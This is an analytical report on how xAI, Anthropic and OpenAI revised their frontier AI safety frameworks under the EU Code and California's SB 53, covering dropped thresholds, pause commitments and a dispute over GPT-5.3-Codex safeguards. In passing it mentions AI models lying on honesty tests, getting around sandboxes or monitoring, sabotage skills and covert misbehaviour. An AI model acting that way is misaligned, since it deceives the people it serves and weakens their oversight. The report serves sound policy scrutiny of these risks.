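For the version of 30 June 2026, xAI replaced most of the old text. It organised the document around the Code's four named risks and cited the Code in footnotes as the source of its terminology. The main changes are these:

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Malicious use and loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
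| Full risk assessment | No fixed interval | At least once a year |
| Rule for releasing a model | Two numerical limits, with room for benefits to outweigh a bad result | Only if xAI determines that the risks are acceptable |
| Named tests | Six, including VCT, Cybench and MASK | None |
| Biology and chemistry | A list of restricted steps | No list |
| Attackers that security measures address | A "motivated non-state actor" | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and others |
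| Internal use | A review before extensive rollout | No separate review |
| Employees' concerns | Anonymous reporting, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation" as one way to detect incidents |
| SB 53 | A statement of compliance | No mention |

Several of the additions require more of xAI than before. A yearly assessment limits how long the company can rely on old results, though the lighter tests in between remain optional. Like the Code's Measure 4.2, the rule for going ahead now covers development and use as well as release. It also requires a safety margin.

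To address cyberattacks, xAI added filters and monitoring of deployed models to its basic refusal policy. It also acknowledged that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help, and it no longer claims that its own models are weaker than a human professional.

The security goal names state-sponsored actors, which goes beyond what the Code requires. It also includes insiders, which answers an objection to the August text. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that an outside criminal could recruit an employee, and noted that Musk had accused an engineer of stealing the company's whole code repository. In one respect, though, the new wording is safer for xAI. In August and December the company stated that its security was "sufficient" to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information, and a successful theft would have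 proved that false. In June it promised to maintain a goal that names the attackers its measures are "designed to protect against". After a theft, xAI could still say it had kept that promise, even though the design had failed.

The removal of the two numerical limits matters most. Suppose xAI had a new model with a 60% dishonesty rate on MASK. Under the December framework, the model would have exceeded a published limit, and xAI would have had to hold it back or argue that the benefits were worth the risk. The June framework has no such limit, so xAI can decide that the risk is acceptable without contradicting its own document.

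The old clause about benefits was permissive, and removing it did tighten the framework. In December, xAI could have identified a serious risk, released the model anyway because it was useful enough, and still claimed to be following its framework, which it can't do now. But xAI also decides what counts as acceptable, so if it wanted to release the model, it could reach the same result by judging the risk differently. Violations of the new rule would therefore be much harder to detect, even though the rule is stricter in form.

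The limits don't seem to have been constraining xAI when it removed them. Two weeks later, it reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67% for Grok 4.5. The lower rate may partly reflect a scoring change, because xAI now uses a modified version of MASK that doesn't count a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. xAI doesn't give a figure under the old scoring, so outsiders can't tell how much the models improved. It describes the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", which is consistent with its removal of the limit.

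A less visible edit narrows the promise of "heightened safeguards". In December xAI still applied them according to the harm a prompt risked. In June it applied them to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction. A request from someone who wants a nerve agent but poses as a chemistry student might have qualified under the old wording because of what the answer could lead to, but now xAI has to detect the intent first. xAI also dropped terrorism and mass violence by other means from the promise.

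xAI also removed some permissive language along with the protective kind. The exceptions for trusted users and for easily found information are gone, and the basic instruction to refuse criminal requests now extends to "dual-use activity". Taken literally, that would cover a great deal of legitimate biology and computer security, so xAI probably applies it more narrowly than it reads.

xAI's June framework drops the December version's provision for staff to report breaches anonymously and its mention of protections for whistleblowers who go to the government. Employees may well keep the same protections under company policy or state law, but the framework no longer commits xAI to them. xAI had already changed its wording from saying it "would" notify law enforcement about an imminent threat to saying it "may", and the June framework removes that option too. Instead, xAI promises to send incident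 reports to the authorities when the law requires it.

### Sentences shared with OpenAI

Part of the June text repeats wording from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document published a month earlier, on 28 May 2026. Two consecutive sentences on how to judge the risk that remains after safeguards, 53 words in all, are identical in both documents. The passages on internal governance are nearly identical apart from the companies' names. Both companies "implement appropriate safety mitigations" while "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy", and they use nearly the same words to describe when they use lighter tests.

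xAI likely borrowed from OpenAI, given the length of the matching passages and the order of the dates. However, two companies writing for the same Code will share some vocabulary, and they might have used the same adviser or template.

xAI's copying is a problem because xAI left out the risk tiers and thresholds that its text refers to. Copying a good safety rule would otherwise be harmless, and even useful if it made frameworks easier to compare. Both companies write that when they decide whether to accept a risk, they "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI then describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. xAI doesn't define a tier for any risk. It also explains how it analyses "whether a threshold has been reached" without stating a threshold.

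In a sentence that both companies' documents share, OpenAI lists human expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to provoke dangerous behaviour), expert consultations and third-party evaluations as further evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold. xAI's version lists only the red-teaming.

The full framework that the AI Office receives under the Code may define the tiers. But under SB 53 the published framework is the one that matters, and a Californian regulator would learn almost nothing from its reference to undefined tiers.

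xAI has since relied on these missing thresholds to show that a model is safe. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published on 12 August, the company writes that its framework "defines the capability thresholds" and that Grok 4.6 scores below them on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Yet the model card cites the June text, which contains no such thresholds. With its safeguards off, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on VCT, about three times the expert average. If xAI has a threshold for that test, it must be higher still. The 15% that the company floated in February 2025 is not a fair comparison, since it apparently applied to a model with safeguards on, but it was at least a number that readers could have argued with.

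The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that xAI and four other developers had published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. xAI is unusual because its shorter framework had two quantitative thresholds and the fuller one has none.

### Which version applies now

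xAI does not state in the June text that it replaces the December one. It almost certainly does, because the two have the same title and xAI cites only the June version in the Grok 4.6 model card. That card, revised on 17 August, is also the latest sign of which version is current, and no later framework appears to have followed.

If the December text has lapsed, xAI addresses SB 53 less fully than it did in January. The company still refers to NIST and ISO standards and to encryption of model weights, but it has removed the review before extensive internal use, the audits by risk owners and the passages on third-party review, which together addressed four of the statute's items. In place of the audits, it mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews". Nothing suggests that SB 53 has stopped applying to xAI, which declared its compliance six months earlier. A separate document could fill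 these gaps, but the framework does not mention one.

Changes on this scale are surely material, so SB 53 required xAI to publish its reasons within 30 days. The June framework has no changelog, version number or explanation for dropping the limits, only a general remark that the company may change its approach as it gains experience. xAI may have published a justification on another page, but the framework doesn't link to one.

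xAI continues to do some of what it no longer promises. For Grok 4.6, it published results on VCT, its modified version of the honesty test MASK, and two of the other tests it had named in December. It also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model so they could check its findings on hacking. xAI could now drop the honesty test or ignore its result without revising its framework, whereas either would have conflicted with the limit it published in December.

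## Anthropic: a compliance document, then a looser voluntary policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a second framework, whereas xAI rewrote a single one for each law. Anthropic kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and in December 2025 published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) to satisfy SB 53. About two months later, it rewrote the RSP and removed the policy's best-known promise, which was to hold back any model it could not make safe enough.

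### What the policy required in May 2025

The baseline is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The safeguards came in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model had to meet ASL-2, the basic set, and a model that reached any of four capability thresholds needed more safeguards. In the threshold names, "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

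| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic then required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 standards for deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop them | ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had yet to write |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risks from misaligned models were down to acceptable levels |
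| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states |

Anthropic quantified the last threshold, AI R&D-5, using growth in "effective compute" (training compute, adjusted for better methods). It estimated that the effective compute behind the best models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it led to two years of such growth in one year, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase.

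Anthropic had to fully test a model once its effective compute reached four times that of the last fully tested model, or once six months of other improvements had accumulated. If Anthropic then couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

Parts of ASL-3 were demanding. Testers had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees to work on security. But version 2.2 made the security standard easier to meet by excluding "sophisticated" insiders from the threats it covered. These were employees who had access to the systems that process model weights, or could request it. Anthropic made this change in the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. It said the weapons threat involves large numbers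 of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft.

If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not do that either, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. The pause rule was narrower than commonly believed, because inadequate protection against misuse did not stop training. For the higher thresholds, Anthropic promised only to define the safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that reached those thresholds.

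A footnote also provided an exception under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

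In July 2025 Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the EU Code. The RSP did not change as a result, and its online version history has no entry between May 2025 and February 2026. Version 2.2 was a poor fit for the Code. It promised ongoing assessment of cyberattacks but set no threshold for them, and it left out persuasion because Anthropic did not think the capability was well enough understood. Its exclusion of sophisticated insiders was also hard to reconcile with the Code's security goal, which has to cover insiders. None of this proves a breach, since the AI Office may have received a fuller framework, but it does mean that Anthropic needed to write something other than the RSP.

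### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published the FCF on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that this made Anthropic the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. The FCF covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the combined risk of sabotage by AI and loss of control. According to Anthropic's announcement, it sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities in each area and explains how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

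Brittney Gallagher, whose article on the companies' broken commitments was discussed earlier in connection with xAI, is much more critical of the document. The table compares her reading and Anthropic's description with RSP 2.2 on the six tests.

| Test | RSP 2.2 | FCF |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research; cyberattacks under assessment | Tiers for cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control |
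| Specificity | Four defined thresholds and detailed criteria for ASL-3 | Tiers, in a text that Gallagher calls "significantly thinner" |
| Force | Mostly "we will" | "Vague and discretionary", in Gallagher's judgement |
| Decision rule | No deployment above a threshold without the required safeguards; a pause in training if security falls short | No binding safeguards attached to the tiers, according to Gallagher |
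| Checkability | Public summaries of test results; a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | SB 53 adds penalties for breaches but no routine inspection |
| Ease of amendment | The board must approve changes, and Anthropic must publish them before they take effect | SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish and justify any material change within 30 days |

The FCF is stricter on scope, most obviously because it has tiers for cyberattacks, but its decision rule appears to be much looser. Gallagher is a critic drawing on a watchdog's work, and her account is harsher than Anthropic's, but the two are compatible. A company can describe the safeguards it uses without promising to apply them to every model in a given tier. SB 53 requires only that description, while the Code requires signatories to outline the safeguards they would need at each tier. If Gallagher is right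 about the public text, the AI Office should have a fuller version.

Several promises therefore seem to have existed only in the voluntary policy, including those to pause training, delete weights that Anthropic could not protect, and withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic's summary of the FCF also omits two smaller promises from RSP 2.2, which were to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep staff from raising safety concerns. The FCF and the RSP both cover model weight security and incidents. The RSP's incident provisions were about internal readiness, with drills for a theft of weights, a severe jailbreak or a pause in training.

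When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that the law would make developers accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties", and gave the RSP as its example of the practice that the law would formalise. Three months later, however, it put forward a different document to comply with the law. Anthropic explained that the RSP would remain voluntary and would reflect what the company believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

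That reason is respectable, since a company that risks a fine for every ambitious promise will make fewer of them, and it can put the rest in a voluntary policy. The drawback is that the law then holds the company to its less ambitious text. Gallagher argues that if the most safety-conscious developer uses compliance to minimise its commitments, the others will follow. OpenAI did adopt a similar pair of documents the next spring.

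Anthropic has since revised the FCF several times, as Zhu found, and at least one change widened its scope. Anthropic did not mention harmful manipulation in its December announcement, but a summary of the FCF that it updated on 23 July 2026 has almost the same list, word for word, with that risk added at the end. Anthropic does not explain the addition there. The most likely reason is that the Code names this risk, while SB 53 does not, and the AI Office was about to start enforcing the Code.

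### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic's December announcement praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". On 24 February 2026, the company abandoned several of its own commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy that it published with a long explanation.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of Anthropic's earlier requirements moved into the second group, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

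| | RSP 2.2 | RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding models back | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Delay in two situations, both defined by what competitors are doing |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Anthropic will keep them or improve on them |
| Security against states | Required at AI R&D-5 | A recommendation to the industry; Anthropic will fund ambitious security research |
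| AI R&D-4 | A threshold that triggers ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment | Removed |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Part of the CBRN thresholds | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Ongoing assessment | Absent |
| Notice to the US government | When a model needs more than ASL-2 | Absent |

The FCF covers cyber, radiological and nuclear risks, so their removal from the RSP matters less than it seems to, although the FCF's provisions may be weaker. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain the removal. They suggest that the company no longer considers these risks likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the RSP addresses.

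On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. But the company added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. The rewrite replaced AI R&D-4 with a threshold at the old AI R&D-5 level, a model that could compress two years of progress into one.

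On the day of that announcement, Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. The new policy requires similar analysis but does not require Anthropic to reach a particular conclusion. Previously, the written case at AI R&D-4 had to explain how Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Under RSP 3.0, Anthropic can report that the risks are high and go ahead anyway if it explains why the benefits justify them.

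Anthropic also changed the burden of proof for automated research. Under version 2.2, the stronger safeguards applied if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Under version 3.0, they apply only once Anthropic determines that the model has crossed it. Uncertain cases therefore no longer trigger the safeguards, and Anthropic itself has complained that models spend a long time in this grey area.

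### When Anthropic would still delay

What remains of the pause commitment is two promises to delay in an appendix to RSP 3.0. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the new threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment as needed until either it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

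Suppose Anthropic has a model that could double the pace of AI progress, but the company's security would not stop a determined state from stealing the weights. Suppose also that a competitor with weaker safeguards is three months behind.

Under RSP 2.2, the model has reached AI R&D-5, which requires security against states. Anthropic must either hold the model back or invoke the footnote, which also requires it to campaign for regulation. Under RSP 3.0, neither promise to delay applies, because a competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic can go ahead, but it must publish its assessment of the risk. If its argument relies heavily on the danger that others pose anyway, it also needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect board members.

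If the competitor were two years behind, Anthropic would have to wait until it could make the strong argument. The promise is therefore firmest when waiting would hurt the company least. It does not cover a close race against a reckless rival, the situation that most worries people who want developers to pause. Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about its competitors is clear or strong enough, and it concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell.

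Anthropic's third promise, which does not involve a delay, is to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if Anthropic could do so at similar or lower cost.

### What it added

The main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers every publicly available model, along with any model in internal use that poses significant extra risk. These internal models include, at a minimum, those used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each threat, Anthropic must describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and say whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose where its practice departed from the previous report.

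According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's Risk Reports look broadly similar in content to the summaries that large developers must already give California and the reports they must give the AI Office. But Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, with some redactions, whereas the Californian summaries are confidential. The voluntary policy therefore goes well beyond both laws in how much it lets the public check.

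Anthropic also has to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which it grades itself. The goals include researching unconventional forms of security and keeping central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or other models. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments. It promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because the company failed to reach it.

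Outside review is the weakest of the additions. Anthropic must commission a review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. The terms of a review are good, since reviewers see a nearly complete text, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their findings. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its announcement that no model counted as highly capable in February, though it also mentioned that pilot reviews were under way. The policy is also inconsistent about when a review is required. In its table of company plans, Anthropic promises outside review for models that reach the threshold for automated research, without mentioning redactions. According to a note, the table adds nothing to the rest of the policy, so the narrower rule presumably applies.

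Anthropic must now share unredacted Risk Reports with employees who hold its regular clearance. It used to give them summaries and share fuller versions with a smaller group. People who report a breach of the policy can choose between at least two recipients.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic's central argument is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the company that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

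In its announcement Anthropic gives three further reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
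- Governments moved more slowly than it had hoped, and the political mood turned against regulation.
- Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a study by the think tank RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is not currently achievable and will probably need help from the national security community.

Anthropic writes that it could have defined the unwritten ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards loosely enough to meet them, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

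Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. Karnofsky wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. This is the best argument for the rewrite, since a rule that punishes a company for an honest test result gives it a motive to find a different one, and outsiders would have had trouble telling. It is also an argument for outside testing, and RSP 3.0 requires very little of it.

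Critics were most upset about the change to the pause commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the main change as Anthropic no longer committing to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first. He mainly questions how far the company's new promises can be trusted if it can drop this one.

In a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always flagged that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He grants that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

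The record supports only part of that reply. Williams and Freund point out that the exception in the first RSP, from 2023, was for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. Version 2.0, from October 2024, introduced the broader exception for any developer that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2023 promise was therefore considerably firmer than the 2025 text, and the February rewrite was at least the second time Anthropic had loosened it. Williams and Freund add that many people took the commitment to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

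Their own view of the rewrite softened as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they see three courses it could have taken: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception later, or drop it openly and offer something in return. They prefer the last. They also worry that other developers will loosen their policies without adding the new reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They think it could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

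Much depends on whether a pause by one company would achieve anything. Williams and Freund think a pause might have sent a credible signal that pushed governments to act, and that a Risk Report describing unacceptable risk will not send one. Anthropic thinks a company that paused would mostly remove itself from the field. Nobody has tried it, so neither side has evidence. The old rule got most of its force from the embarrassment of breaking a public promise, and after the rewrite Anthropic will have no such promise to break if it someday faces that choice.

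Williams and Freund also argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. RSP 2.2 obliged it to invest significantly in doing so if it ever used the exception. Version 3.0 calls for it to report the steps it took. In June 2026 Anthropic did publish proposals for AI legislation, arguing that Congress should not override state laws unless it enacts a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes.

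### Four more versions by July

Anthropic had revised the RSP three times between September 2023 and May 2025. After the February rewrite it issued four further versions in less than five months. Anthropic gives its reasons for the first three:

- Version 3.1, in April, spells out that the threshold for automated research means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic also added a reminder that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. A freedom to pause is not a promise, so the addition changes nothing.
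- Version 3.2, later in April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and gives it the power to approve the reviewers. This is a real tightening, because the Trust can now ask for a review where the policy does not require one.
- Version 3.3, in May, revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to track the threat more closely, and refines the rules for updates between Risk Reports.

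The weapons threshold came to require less damage but more capability from the model, judging by the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. In February, a model reached the threshold if it significantly helped a team cause damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July, damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough, but the model had to stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, from the design of a weapon to its use. A model that helped a team a great deal but still left it needing such a specialist might have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the July one.

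The research threshold changed again too. A model now also reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. That may be easier to recognise than the other criterion, a doubling of progress that Anthropic has to attribute at least plausibly to automation.

### Whether SB 53 covered the loosened promises

It almost certainly did not, at least under the arrangement Anthropic chose. Thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic named the FCF as its compliance framework for the law and called the RSP voluntary. It reinforced the separation in a footnote to RSP 3.0, which says that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that Anthropic deals with statutory definitions such as SB 53's in "separate compliance frameworks".

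California's Attorney General could still have argued that Anthropic had two frameworks and had to follow both. RSP 2.2 fits SB 53's broad definition of a framework well, and it remained in force for the first 54 days of 2026. Anthropic wrote it before the law existed, so it contains no footnote setting the statute aside. Even in version 3.0, Anthropic admits that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements". A court would probably have given more weight to the document Anthropic had published to comply with SB 53.

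Anthropic could have removed the pause promise just as lawfully in its February rewrite if the promise had been in the FCF. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons, and Anthropic published both on the same day.

The separation would have mattered if Anthropic had left the promise in the RSP and then broken it. Releasing a model without the required safeguards would have breached RSP 2.2. But according to Gallagher, the FCF contains no such rule, and if that is right, the company would have faced criticism but no fine. Likewise, if Anthropic now published a Risk Report late or left out a model it should have covered, it would be breaking only a voluntary policy.

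The EU Code comes closer to the old pause commitment, because Measure 4.2 lets Anthropic go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. As worded, that rule does not depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could try to make them depend on what competitors do, but it would have to justify that to the AI Office.

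## OpenAI: from the Preparedness Framework to the Frontier Governance Framework

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has both a voluntary framework and a compliance document, but it did not publish the compliance document until 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In the meantime, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating its voluntary framework and thereby violating SB 53.

### What the 2025 framework required

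Version 2 of OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, three months before the Commission published the Code. OpenAI wrote it to prepare for "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework set two thresholds for each of three tracked categories of capability.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
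|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
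| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Models that reached the High capability level needed security controls during development, and those that reached High in biology or cybersecurity also needed safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards it would require during the development of Critical models, so for each category it added an instruction to "halt further development" until it had done so. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

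OpenAI could also lower its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change, and its safeguards remained stronger than the other developer's. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends whether to release a model. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group, but the board may reverse the decision.

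OpenAI placed five "research categories", which had no thresholds, below the tracked categories. One of them was long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It became important in the 2026 dispute.

Version 2 also dropped persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked since the first version in December 2023. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the removal the day after OpenAI published the new text. OpenAI said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracking, which included that a risk be measurable and that its harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It did not specify which criteria persuasion failed. It planned to handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning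 with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society had to deal with part of the problem but didn't think this excused OpenAI from doing its share. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe. The lack of a good test for how close a model was to that level is a better defence of removing persuasion, but OpenAI also left persuasion out of its research categories, which were meant for dangers it could not yet measure well.

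### The framework in force when SB 53 began

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, OpenAI's framework under SB 53 was almost certainly the Preparedness Framework, although the evidence is indirect. In February, critics accused OpenAI of breaking the law by departing from this document. OpenAI's reported reply disputed the meaning of one clause but did not argue that the document had no legal force, which would have been a simpler defence. OpenAI named a different text as its SB 53 framework only in May, so if the Preparedness Framework had not filled that role, the company would have had no framework to comply with for almost five months.

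The Preparedness Framework met some of SB 53's requirements better than others. It described OpenAI's thresholds, safeguards, security controls and internal governance in more detail than the seven sentences xAI added for SB 53. But it addressed harms starting at thousands of casualties, while the statute's threshold is more than 50. It also included a process for security incidents but none for the wider class of critical safety incidents in SB 53.

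### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of one table

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule out that it was High. In one test, a set of attacks on simulated networks, the model succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the previous coding model.

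The Preparedness Framework lists what OpenAI must do about a model at each threshold. At the High threshold for cybersecurity, it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model that causes harm on its own initiative, rather than a person who misuses it. According to the framework, a model that combined long-range autonomy with the ability to get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring might undermine the company's control over every other danger.

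The Midas Project argued that High capability in cybersecurity was enough to trigger the safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It had already given this reading in a note in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

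The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI included the condition in its description of the risk but not in the requirement. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI already proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models with long-range autonomy that reach High in any category, so the cybersecurity clause adds little on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI could answer that the report is only a "potential response" there, and that the clause makes it a requirement for cybersecurity.

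OpenAI's reading is harder to reconcile with the appendix on misalignment safeguards, which lists a model's lack of autonomy as one of the arguments that could show that the risk is under control. This suggests that OpenAI should have argued the point in a safeguards report, where its advisory group would have had to judge the evidence, instead of using it as a reason not to need a report. At least one outside reader had read the clause literally when it was new. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 review, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

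Even on OpenAI's reading, the release depended on a judgement that the company could not test well. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well models work at a computer's command line. Other results pointed in both directions:

- GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.
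- OpenAI itself wrote that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert misbehaviour but strong skills at sabotage. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do.

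The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI also applied two standards of proof to the same model. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because OpenAI could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because the model "did not demonstrate" it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading. But its monitoring of internal use reviewed what models did only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report.

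The accusation was that OpenAI had promised a particular precaution and released the model without it. This does not show that the model was dangerous to use. OpenAI said its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment, and the company had spent months on safeguards against misuse. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. His group argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

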